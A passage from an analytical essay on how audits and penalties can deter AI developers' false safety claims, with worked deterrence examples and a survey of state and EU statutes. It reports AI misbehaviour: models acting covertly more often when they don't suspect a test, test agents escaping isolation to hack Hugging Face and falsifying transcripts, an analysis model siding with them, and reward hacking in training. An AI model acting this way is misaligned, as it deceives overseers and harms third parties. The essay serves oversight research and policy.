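At d = 0.8 this is 2/16, or 0.125, and the lying rate that produces it rises from 0.44 to 0.57. At d = 0.5 it is 0.2, which is the fraction of false claims when every unsafe developer lies. Below d = 0.5, audits aren't worth their cost even then, so the regulator stops auditing.

| Detection rate | Audit probability needed to deter | Lying rate, case by case | Loss per developer, case by case | Loss per developer, with commitment |
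|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 2.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | none is enough | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When audits catch between 20% and 50% of the false claims they examine, they could stop all lying, but only a regulator that has committed to them in advance will carry them out. Commitment saves 1.46 per developer when audits catch every false claim they examine and 3.36 when they miss half.

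Larger harms make the regulator more willing to audit, but they don't make its audits deter lying. Suppose the harm averted is 2,000 and the detection rate is 0.1. The regulator audits all 100 claims and exposes two of the 20 false ones. A liar still expects a net gain of 9 − 4 = 5, so all 20 will lie again.

### Frequency against depth

A regulator can often choose between a quick check and a thorough one. To raise pd to 0.2, it has to audit each claim with probability 0.2/d, which costs 0.2c/d per claim on average. Among audits that detect enough to deter false claims (d of at least 0.2), the committed regulator should therefore pick the one with the lowest c/d, the cost per unit of detection.

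Suppose a shallow audit costs 1 and exposes 40% of false claims, while a deep one costs 3 and exposes 90%. The cost per unit of detection, c/d, is then 2.5 for the shallow audit and 3.33 for the deep one. Shallow audits are the cheaper deterrent, since deterrence takes 40 of them, at a cost of 40, or about 18 deep ones, at a cost of 53. They are also better when the regulator decides case by case, because the fraction of false claims in that equilibrium is c/d divided by L. That fraction would be 0.57 with shallow audits and 0.8 if the regulator had only deep ones.

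The ranking depends on the penalty being large. If the penalty fell from 40 to 5, pd would have to reach 0.67 to deter false claims. Shallow audits couldn't reach that level even if the regulator used one on every claim, but deep audits still could, with an audit probability of 0.74.

Repeating a shallow audit is an imperfect substitute for a deep one. Three shallow audits of the same claim cost as much as one deep audit, and together they expose 78% of false claims if each has an independent 40% chance of detecting one. If all three examine the same evidence, the second and third find nothing new, and the detection rate stays at 40%.

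This comparison counts only deterrence. Some unsafe products will come with a safety claim whatever the regulator does, perhaps because the developer doesn't know about the fault or doesn't fear the penalty. Suppose 3 claims in 100 are like this, and audits find these faults as easily as they find lies. If finding a fault averts a harm of 20, a shallow audit saves 0.24 on average and a deep one saves 0.54. Both savings are less than the cost of the audit, so the regulator should audit no more than deterrence requires. If the harm is 200, the savings are 2.4 and 5.4, and either kind of audit is worth doing on every claim. A regulator that already audits every claim can detect more only by auditing more deeply. It should do so in this case, because the saving per claim after costs is 2.4 for a deep audit and 1.4 for a shallow one.

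### False alarms

An audit can also condemn a safe product. Call the chance of this a, the false alarm rate. A safe developer that suffers a false alarm loses the same 50 as an exposed liar, its gain of 10 and the penalty of 40. If the regulator audits just often enough to deter lying, the safe developer's expected payoff is

G − pa(G + F) = G(1 − a/d).

With a detection rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, this comes to 9.4 instead of 10. An unsafe developer that admits its problem gets 0, so 9.4 is the most a developer would spend on making its product safe. As the false alarm rate approaches the detection rate, safe and unsafe products become equally likely to fail the audit, and the incentive to make a product safe disappears.

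False alarms can reverse the choice between shallow and deep audits. Suppose shallow audits wrongly fail 10% of safe products and deep audits wrongly fail 5%. The reward for being safe is then 7.5 under shallow audits and 9.4 under deep ones. A developer that could fix its product at a cost of 8 would do so only if it expected a deep audit. Otherwise it would admit the fault and withdraw, depriving the public of a product that could have been made safe.

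Raising the penalty doesn't change this average, because the regulator needs fewer audits and so raises fewer false alarms, but it does make each false alarm more damaging. With a penalty of 80, a wrongly condemned developer loses 90 instead of 50, which a small company may not survive.

False alarms also make the regulator's commitment harder to keep. If the regulator has deterred all lying, every audit that a developer fails is a false alarm, about one for every 100 developers in this example. The regulator can work this out and will be tempted to waive the penalty, and if developers expect leniency, the audits stop deterring them. One remedy is to impose the penalty only after a second, independent audit confirms the first. This cuts the false alarm rate to 0.0025, but it also cuts the detection rate to 0.64, so the regulator has to start more audits. Its costs rise from 40 to about 53,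 while safe developers avoid almost all of their previous losses from false alarms.

### Checking whether a model has forgotten data

These examples treat the two error rates as given. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives them for one kind of AI audit. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their data. But a model already trained on the data keeps some of its influence after the records are erased, and retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive. Machine unlearning is a set of cheaper methods that reduce the influence of particular data. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, which tempts the operator to do it badly.

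The thoroughness of unlearning has a standard measure, ε. At ε = 0, the model is statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, and higher values allow more traces to remain. The auditor tests the hypothesis that the model never saw the data. Its test can raise a false alarm about an operator that complied, or it can miss one that didn't. The definition of ε limits how rare these errors can be. In particular, the chance of a miss is at least

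(1 − δ − a)e^(−ε),

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and a is the false alarm rate. Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor has a test good enough to reach this limit, that it runs m independent tests, and that it punishes the operator if any of them fails. Setting δ and a to zero, as they do in their main analysis, gives a detection rate of

d = 1 − e^(−mε).

The chance of detection here depends on the violation as well as the audit, because careless unlearning leaves more for the auditor to find. With a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test and 5% of the training data to delete, the paper's equations give ε = 0.14 for the operator and about 7.4 tests for the auditor. A single test would catch the operator 13% of the time, and all the tests together would catch it 64% of the time.

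If 25% of the data must be deleted, proper unlearning does more damage to the model, so the operator lets ε rise to 0.18. This makes the violation easier to detect, so the auditor drops to 7.1 tests and still catches the operator 72% of the time. Lin and colleagues call this an audit paradox because more deletion requests lead to less auditing, though the reduction is slight with these numbers. They suggest that it may explain why China has told companies to audit their data handling less often. The match is only rough, because they infer from Europe's experience that China will have many deletion requests.

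The paper also compares secret and announced audits. As in Maschler's arms-control model, the auditor always does better by announcing its plan first. But this auditor keeps the fines, and if it cares enough about revenue, it will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret, even though this makes unlearning worse.

The detection formula seems to overstate an auditor's chance of catching a false claim. The same theorem also limits a test's detection rate to e^ε times its false alarm rate, plus the tiny δ. At ε = 0.14 the multiplier is 1.15, so a test that wrongly accuses 5% of compliant operators can catch at most 5.8% of noncompliant ones, well short of 13%. Running more tests on the same model doesn't help, because together they amount to one larger test with the same limit. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of a single model may share errors. Punishing operators for any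 single failure would also punish more innocent ones: with seven independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, 30% of operators that had deleted everything would fail at least one.

The limit matters much less for flagrant violations. At ε = 3, a test with a 5% false alarm rate could detect up to 95% of violators. An auditor that wants to avoid false accusations can therefore enforce a loose deletion standard but not a strict one, however many tests it runs. Lin and colleagues calibrated their model on a small program that recognises handwritten digits, so their figures aren't estimates for frontier models. But the limit follows from the definition of ε and applies to a model of any size.

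### Access and time

Nobody can derive a detection rate this neatly for a frontier developer's safety claims. An audit detects a false claim only if it covers the part of the company where the evidence lies, and the auditor obtains that evidence and recognises what it means. If each of these three steps had an even chance of succeeding, the detection rate would be 0.125, which in the running example is too low for any number of audits to deter lying.

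Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the second, auditors examine the whole company and get more non-public information, so they take less on trust. That information could include the model's internal workings, training records, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

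To deter false claims, an audit has to work against a developer that is lying. An auditor who relies on the company's own account may be good at catching honest mistakes but poor at catching false claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when it tested GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. That is reasonable if OpenAI answered honestly. But a developer prepared to publish a false safety claim could also fill in a checklist falsely, although it would have to involve more staff in the lie and leave a written record of it.

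Time also limits what an audit can find. Outside evaluators' access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. A few days is enough to run tests they have already prepared, while several weeks also gives them time to design new ones, investigate odd results and repeat tests that went wrong. But the product can change during a long audit, leaving the findings out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

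### The finished model and its history

Evaluators usually test the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that the final version is the wrong place to look for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. A final version could hide scheming from evaluators if it misbehaved only when it could get away with it and if they couldn't interpret its reasoning. An earlier version might have shown visible signs of scheming before further training removed them.

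Apollo, which tests models for deception, describes three kinds of assessment. In the first, evaluators test intermediate versions of the model, either directly or by sending the developer a set of tests to run. In the second, they inspect the training data and the tasks and rewards that shaped the model's behaviour. In the third, they review the decisions the developer made during development, including what warning signs it saw and how it responded. The more an evaluator sees, the more trade secrets the developer puts at risk, so Apollo suggests starting with older training runs or small portions of data.

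Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet observed scheming emerge in a real training run. Apollo also intends to do such assessments itself. The case for examining a model's history is stronger when the auditor wants to know whether the developer is lying. A safety claim is a lie only if the developer knew better, and the finished product gives little evidence of what anyone knew. At Boeing, the revealing evidence was a simulator test from 2012. For an AI developer, it might be a warning sign during training that the company noticed, trained away and left out of its system card. A review of decisions could uncover this if the auditor can compare the developer's log with the original training records.

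Apollo estimates that these assessments would not delay releases, because evaluators could work during training. If so, they may burden developers less than a long audit of the final model.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Testing is informative only if a model behaves in tests much as it does in use. Some models can now tell whether they are being tested or used, an ability known as evaluation awareness. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that underperform on tests of dangerous abilities or appear more cooperative than they are.

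Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, reports an experiment with OpenAI's model o3. The model acted covertly in 13.2% of cases. When the researchers removed the parts of its reasoning in which it speculated about being in a test, the rate rose to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If a safety standard allowed a rate of up to 20%, this model would pass an ordinary test but fail one in which it didn't suspect it was being tested. Repeating the ordinary test wouldn't correct this error, because it would only estimate the lower rate more precisely.

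Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but models don't always write down their suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic found stated awareness at a rate of 0.8% in its Mythos Preview model and, by examining the model's internal activity, unstated awareness at 6.5%. An outside auditor can do this only if the developer grants the same access. Apollo and AVERI argue that auditors should by default get whatever access the developer's own evaluators had. Both organisations have an interest in wider access for auditors, but an auditor can't check a claim that rests on a measurement only the developer can make.

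When a model misleads its developer as well as the auditor, the developer's safety claim is an honest error, and a penalty for lying won't prevent it. Deeper access can still reveal that the product is unsafe. O'Brien also recommends stronger safeguards after release, which don't depend on tests having caught the problem.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and, in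 unusual detail, what they might have missed.

The investigation covered seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that account also covers what happened before and after the attack, but the outside researchers had not seen it and did not check its claims. Their detection rate for false claims outside the agreed scope was therefore zero.

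Within that scope, they depended on OpenAI for data. They could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two.

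Wijk and colleagues then tested how complete the larger set was. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could copy this method, because a developer that wanted to hide something would have to alter two sets of records consistently. But the method measures how much of the activity the auditor can see, which can differ greatly from the chance of exposing a lie. If a developer chose which records to withhold, the missing 5% would be the records that mattered. The researchers noticed no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts.

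They also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The attacking agents had also falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

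All this took about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free, and a lot of help from OpenAI's staff. The researchers also knew from the start that an attack had happened and roughly when. If a routine safety claim was false, an auditor checking it wouldn't know where to look, and the developer would have a strong reason not to help.

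## Penalties that are capped, uncertain or doubted

Weak audits matter less if the penalty for a false claim is large enough. If the penalty in the running example rose from 40 to 990, a 1% chance of exposure would be enough to deter lying, since 10/1,000 = 0.01. A regulator whose audits expose only 20% of the false claims they examine could reach that 1% by auditing one claim in twenty instead of every claim. This is Gary Becker's trade of less frequent detection for harsher penalties, and it requires the regulator to commit to its audit rate.

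### Why penalties stop rising

A developer can't lose more than it has, a limit that economists call limited liability. If it can pay at most 50, a penalty of 990 deters it no more than a penalty of 50, and the deterrence threshold can't fall below 10/60, or 0.17. For a start-up that can pay only 5, the threshold is 0.67 however large the official penalty. The largest AI developers could pay almost any fine, but the law usually caps their fines far below the level that would bankrupt them.

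The law limits penalties for lesser offences partly so that it can punish worse ones more severely. George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that an offender who already faces the maximum penalty has nothing more to lose by doing greater harm. If a developer already faced ruin for exaggerating one test result, further penalties could not deter it from also hiding a dangerous fault.

Courts also object to punishments that seem out of proportion to the offence. In 1994 Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash, having told customs officers that he and his wife were carrying $15,000. The money was lawfully his, and he could have taken it with him if he had declared it. The government wanted to keep all of it. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that this would violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines, partly because his failure to declare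 the money had deprived the government only of information. A developer caught before its product had hurt anyone could make a similar argument, although a false safety claim, unlike undeclared cash, exposes other people to danger.

A judge or jury that finds a penalty too harsh may acquit to avoid imposing it. James Andreoni showed in 1991 that raising fines can therefore weaken deterrence. Suppose a court would always impose a penalty of 40 on a caught developer but would impose a penalty of 80 only 40% of the time. Raising the penalty from 40 to 80 would lower the expected penalty from 40 to 32, and the regulator would have to raise its audit probability from 0.2 to 0.24.

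### A penalty of 80 or nothing

Developers rarely know what penalty a false claim would bring. Suppose the penalty in the running example is either 80 or 0, with equal chance, instead of 40, perhaps depending on which judge hears the case. The expected penalty is still 40, so the threshold is still 0.2 for a developer that doesn't know which penalty it will face and cares only about the average.

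Limited liability makes the same uncertainty harmful. If the developer can pay at most 50, the possible penalties are 50 and 0, which average 25, and the threshold rises to 10/35, or about 0.29. A cap reduces only the largest penalties, so it raises the threshold most when a penalty is huge but unlikely. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 400 also averages 40, but a cap of 50 reduces that average to 5 and raises the threshold to 0.67.

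The outcome is very different if developers find out in advance what the penalty will be. They might find out when a new government tells prosecutors to leave some companies alone, or when a lawyer spots a gap in the statute. A developer that knows the penalty will be 80 stops lying at an audit probability of 0.11. If it knows the penalty will be 0, only an audit probability of 1 removes its reason to lie.

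| What the developer believes about the penalty | Audit probability needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 40 for certain | 0.20 |
| 80 or 0, with equal chance | 0.20 |
| 80 or 0, with equal chance, but it can pay at most 50 | 0.29 |
| 80 for certain | 0.11 |
| 0 for certain | 1 |

Suppose the regulator keeps auditing at a rate just above 0.2 because it knows the penalty averages 40. The ten unsafe developers that expect a penalty of 80 admit their problems, and the ten that expect no penalty lie. The regulator audits 18 of the 90 safety claims it receives and exposes two of the ten false ones. The other eight unsafe products cause a total harm of 160, so the regulator's loss is 1.96 per developer, compared with 0.32 when everyone faced a penalty of 40. The average penalty and the audit rate are the same in both cases, and the loss differs only because developers know more about the penalties they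 face.

Developers may also doubt that any penalty will follow. If they think the regulator is as likely as not to drop or lose the case, a penalty of 40 deters them only as much as a certain penalty of 20. The threshold is then 0.33 if they also lose the gain when exposed and 0.5 if they keep it. If they put the chance of punishment at one in four, the thresholds rise to 0.5 and 1. A developer that keeps its gain and puts the chance below one in four will lie even if an audit is certain.

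Delay weakens a penalty's deterrent effect, as doubt does. Boeing paid its criminal penalty more than four years after its employees misled the FAA. For a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, a penalty of 40 due in five years is worth about 25 today, which raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.29.

### Risk aversion and ambiguity

A risk-averse developer would rather pay 40 for certain than face an even chance of paying 80 or nothing. If it owns 100 and values wealth by its logarithm, meaning that it cares about percentage changes, a certain penalty of 40 deters it once the audit probability reaches about 0.16. If the penalty is equally likely to be 80 or 0, that threshold falls to about 0.11. Uncertainty about the penalty therefore helps the regulator, as long as the developer has no inside information.

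It is less clear that companies dislike risk. Investors with shares in many firms can tolerate a loss at one of them, so they would want its managers to care only about the average outcome. Managers are more cautious because they could lose their jobs. A firm close to bankruptcy may even seek risk, since its owners keep the gains and creditors bear most of the loss. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell added in 1979 that bearing risk itself makes risk-averse people worse off, so society may do better with smaller fines and more frequent checks, even though the checks cost more.

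Risk aversion concerns known odds, whereas *ambiguity* means that people don't know the odds. Suppose a regulator announces only that it will audit between 10% and 30% of claims. A developer that treats this as 20% expects to break even by lying. A pessimistic developer that acts as if the figure were 25% expects to lose 2.5, and an optimistic one that assumes 15% expects to gain 2.5. In 2005, Arthur Snow and Ronald Warren proved more generally that greater ambiguity about the audit probability makes taxpayers who dislike ambiguity more honest and those who like it less honest.

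The effect of keeping audit rates vague therefore depends on whether companies assume the worst or the best. It probably also fades, because companies can count past audits and hire the officials who used to schedule them. A regulator can get the benefits of surprise more reliably by publishing the rate and keeping secret which companies it will audit. Vague penalties have the same problem. A company told only that the fine is between 0 and 80 can assume it is 80 and report honestly at an audit probability of 0.11, or assume it is 0 and lie even at 0.9.

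### Vague legal standards

A developer may also be unsure what counts as a violation. The laws on AI safety statements prohibit "misleading" claims, and whether a claim was misleading can depend on how much testing a court thinks the developer should have done before making it. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that this uncertainty can make firms too careful or not careful enough.

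Suppose each safety test costs a developer 1, and a court will impose a penalty of 40 if an audit finds that the developer claimed safety after too few tests. The audit probability is 0.3, so falling short costs 12 on average. If everyone knows that the court requires ten tests, the developer runs ten, because 10 is less than 12. If the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from nine to eleven tests, the developer runs eleven, which costs 11 and removes the risk of a penalty. This is probably more than the law requires. But if the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from seven to thirteen, removing the risk costs 13, so it's cheaper to run no tests and accept the expected penalty of 12. Running some tests but fewer than thirteen is worse than either, because the developer would pay for the tests and still risk the penalty.

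Slightly vague rules can therefore make a developer too cautious, while very vague rules can lead it to take no care at all. A higher penalty would restore the incentive to be careful, but it would also make the developer run all thirteen tests. Clearer rules would achieve more with less burden, and a regulator could provide them by publishing examples of claims it had found misleading.

Even a clear standard leaves the problem of proving a violation from a limited number of tests. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can use such evidence to keep every non-compliant AI provider out of a market without also driving out compliant ones. They prove that it can do so only if every random mixture of failing products also fails the standard. (The set of failing products must also include its own boundary.)

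Suppose a rule requires a model to be at least 60% accurate for each of two groups of users. A model that scores 90% and 50% fails, and so does one that scores 50% and 90%. But a provider that switches between them at random scores 70% for each group, the same as a model that is 70% accurate for both. A penalty based only on test results must treat these two cases alike, so one heavy enough to deter providers from using either failing model will also deter them from using the good one. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists often create this problem, because a product that fails any item fails the whole list. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator would have to look beyond test results, for instance at how the provider assembled its product.

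### Certainty against severity

Becker's trade assumes that doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment. Criminologists mostly disagree. Daniel Nagin concluded in 2013 that the certainty of being caught deters crime, and that there is much less evidence that harsher punishment does. Most of this research concerns street crime and prison sentences, where the choice is often between a long sentence and a longer one. But in a laboratory experiment that Lana Friesen published in 2012, raising a fine deterred people more than an equivalent increase in the chance of being fined.

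Some of the best evidence on companies concerns the credibility of penalties. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, because mills other than the one fined also improved their behaviour. The law had always allowed such fines, so the mills seem to have learned that the regulator would impose them.

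Certainty also works better for a reason unrelated to psychology. If a caught developer forfeits its gain, more frequent audits reduce the gain it can expect from lying, even when the expected penalty stays the same. Suppose the gain is 10 and the regulator keeps the expected penalty pF at 8. With an audit probability of 0.1 and a penalty of 80, lying is worth 9 − 8 = 1. With a probability of 0.2 and a penalty of 40, it is worth 0, and with 0.4 and 20 it is worth −2. So even a developer that cares only about averages responds more to frequent audits than to larger penalties.

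Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran a similar comparison while training AI models. Developers often train a language model by having a second model, the reward model, score its answers. The language model learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that aren't better. Wang and colleagues treated the language model as a firm and the reward model as its regulator. They measured true quality with two stronger reward models, and called any score that this quality didn't justify "rent".

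An audit replaced an answer's score with its true score and deducted a fine proportional to any rent above a tolerated level. In three versions of the experiment, the researchers varied the audit probability but kept the expected fine the same. The probabilities were 2%, 5% and 20%, with fine rates of 50, 20 and 5 respectively. Wang and colleagues trained three models under each policy. Other AI models then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model.

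Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Without audits, the trained models won 66.6% of the comparisons. The rare, severe audits raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% of answers raised it to 71.4%. Across the three policies, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). The severe audits halved the share of the improvement in scores that came from rent, but they didn't make the answers much better.

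One explanation is that a huge fine disrupts training. A model learns from small batches of answers, and when one answer receives a huge fine, it dominates the next adjustment to the model. Wang and colleagues found that the most extreme training signals were almost four times as large under the severe policy as under the mild one. A company doesn't learn about fines this way, because it can read the statute and ask its lawyers before it has ever paid one.

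Forfeiture may account for some of the result too, since an audited answer lost its rent as well as incurring the fine. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing 5% of answers without a fine. The win rate rose by only 1.4 points, and they concluded that most of the effect came from deterrence. But they didn't repeat the test at 20%. If the effect of forfeiture grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would be 5.6 points there, more than the whole improvement of 4.8 points.

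The experiment also compared random audits with targeted audits of suspicious answers, meaning those on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. Both improved the answers by about the same amount per audit. With targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which might suggest that the model was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was too small to rule out chance.

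The language models in this experiment had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and Wang and colleagues make no claims about real regulators. The models had no information about the rules and couldn't plan ahead or choose between lying and admitting a fault. The result is useful for people who train AI models, but it doesn't settle how companies respond to fines.

### Firms that redesign the violation

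A company that pays a limited fine can then commit a slightly different offence. It might, for instance, withdraw a misleading claim about one test and make a new claim about another. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a repeated game. The regulator commits to a method of detecting violations. If it catches and punishes the firm, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the violation, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. With limited penalties, the game has three possible equilibria. The firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognises the violation, or keep redesigning it forever.

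A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these arise. Suppose a violation earns the firm 10 a month, the penalty is 40 and a redesign costs 20. The first version is profitable only if it lasts more than four months. Each later version must also cover the redesign, so it has to last more than six. If the regulator takes less than four months to detect a violation, the firm complies fully. If detection takes five months, the firm commits the violation once and then stops, and if it takes a year, the firm never stops.

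Suppose the slow regulator improves its monitoring and cuts its detection time from twelve months to eight. Redesign is still profitable, so the firm replaces each version as soon as the regulator punishes it. The regulator handles 50% more cases a year, but the public suffers as much harm as before. The harm begins to fall only when detection takes less than six months. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern when a regulator uses AI to monitor firms: investment below a critical level can produce congestion instead of deterrence. If the firm also uses AI to make redesigns cheaper, the critical level rises. In the example, cutting the cost of a redesign from 20 to 5 means the regulator must detect violations within four and a half months instead of six.

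False alarms add to the congestion when people have to review what the AI flags. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 products, of which 20 violate the rules, and it flags 90% of the violations and 5% of the compliant products. It will raise 67 flags, of which 18 are correct. If the staff can review only 30, they will find about eight violations. Flagging every violation would raise this to about nine, but cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would leave only about 28 flags, so the staff could review them all and find all 18 flagged violations. Jin and colleagues conclude that the false alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of monitoring in these conditions.

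A larger penalty would solve the problem in the example even if monitoring did not improve. If detection takes a year, a penalty above 120 makes even the first version unprofitable. The model therefore matters most when the law keeps penalties low.

### What the statutes allow

Three American states have passed laws against false safety statements by frontier AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Penalties for large developers depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation.

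New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, before a deal with the governor cut both amounts by nine-tenths. Illinois copied the lower amounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Illinois act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. (Unlike the other two laws, it also requires independent audits.)

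The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article covers providers that intentionally or negligently break their duties under the act, and those that give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. It doesn't specifically cover false statements to the public. Fines must be proportionate, so actual fines may be lower than the maximum.

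Suppose a false safety claim lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $100 million. The table compares this gain with the maximum penalties, counting one euro as one dollar. It assumes that audits expose every false claim and that the developer loses only the fine and possibly the gain.

| Maximum penalty | Audit probability needed if the gain is retained | Audit probability needed if the gain is forfeited |
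|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York or Illinois) | none is enough | 0.99 |
| $3 million (later violations in New York or Illinois) | none is enough | 0.97 |
| $600 million (EU, for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion) | 0.17 | 0.14 |

At the Illinois maximum penalty, no audit frequency can deter a developer that keeps its gain from a false claim. Even if it were certain to be audited, the developer would be at least $97 million better off after paying the penalty. If it forfeits the gain, the regulator has to audit about 99% of claims, and audits that missed one false claim in ten would be too weak to deter it at any frequency. For the smallest of the large developers, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

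These sums assume a single violation. If a court treated each repetition of a false claim as a separate violation, the developer would owe $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the rest, so 34 violations would total $100 million. A developer can't easily predict how a court will count violations, so the maximum is uncertain even when the statute states the amount per violation.

### Losses beyond the fine

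The fine may be the smallest part of the penalty F. If exposure also cost the developer in the example $400 million in lost business, the threshold would fall to about 0.25, even if the developer kept its gain and paid a fine of only $1 million.

Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. They estimated that the damage to a company's reputation was more than seven times as large as all its legal penalties. But when Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied companies that had broken environmental rules, they found that the fall in share value was about the same size as the legal penalties, so those companies had lost little or nothing in reputation.

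The usual explanation is that a company loses business when it has cheated the people it trades with. Investors who discover false accounts stop trusting the company, while a paper mill's customers don't suffer when it pollutes a river. By this reasoning, a developer that lied about how well it protected customers' data would lose a lot of business. A lie about whether its model could help strangers build a weapon is closer to pollution, since most of the victims would never have been customers. The state laws focus most on claims about dangers like this.

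Customers also need a safer developer to switch to. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) points out that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have. A customer worried by OpenAI's agents therefore had no obviously safer choice among the large developers. OpenAI may have faced more pressure from politics than from its customers. In November 2026 it named four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the decision to political pressure, and OpenAI linked it to a non-binding accord that leading developers had signed at the White House.

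Lawsuits can add to these losses. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over risks to ChatGPT's users. The claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. If that threat is credible, it could deter false claims even when the company could easily afford the fine, because an executive can't spread the risk as shareholders can. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attributed to ChatGPT.

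### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had acted without permission. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped.

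The state also alleges false reporting. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own policies. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That gap alone doesn't prove OpenAI knowingly misstated the total. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with published material and redacted messages.

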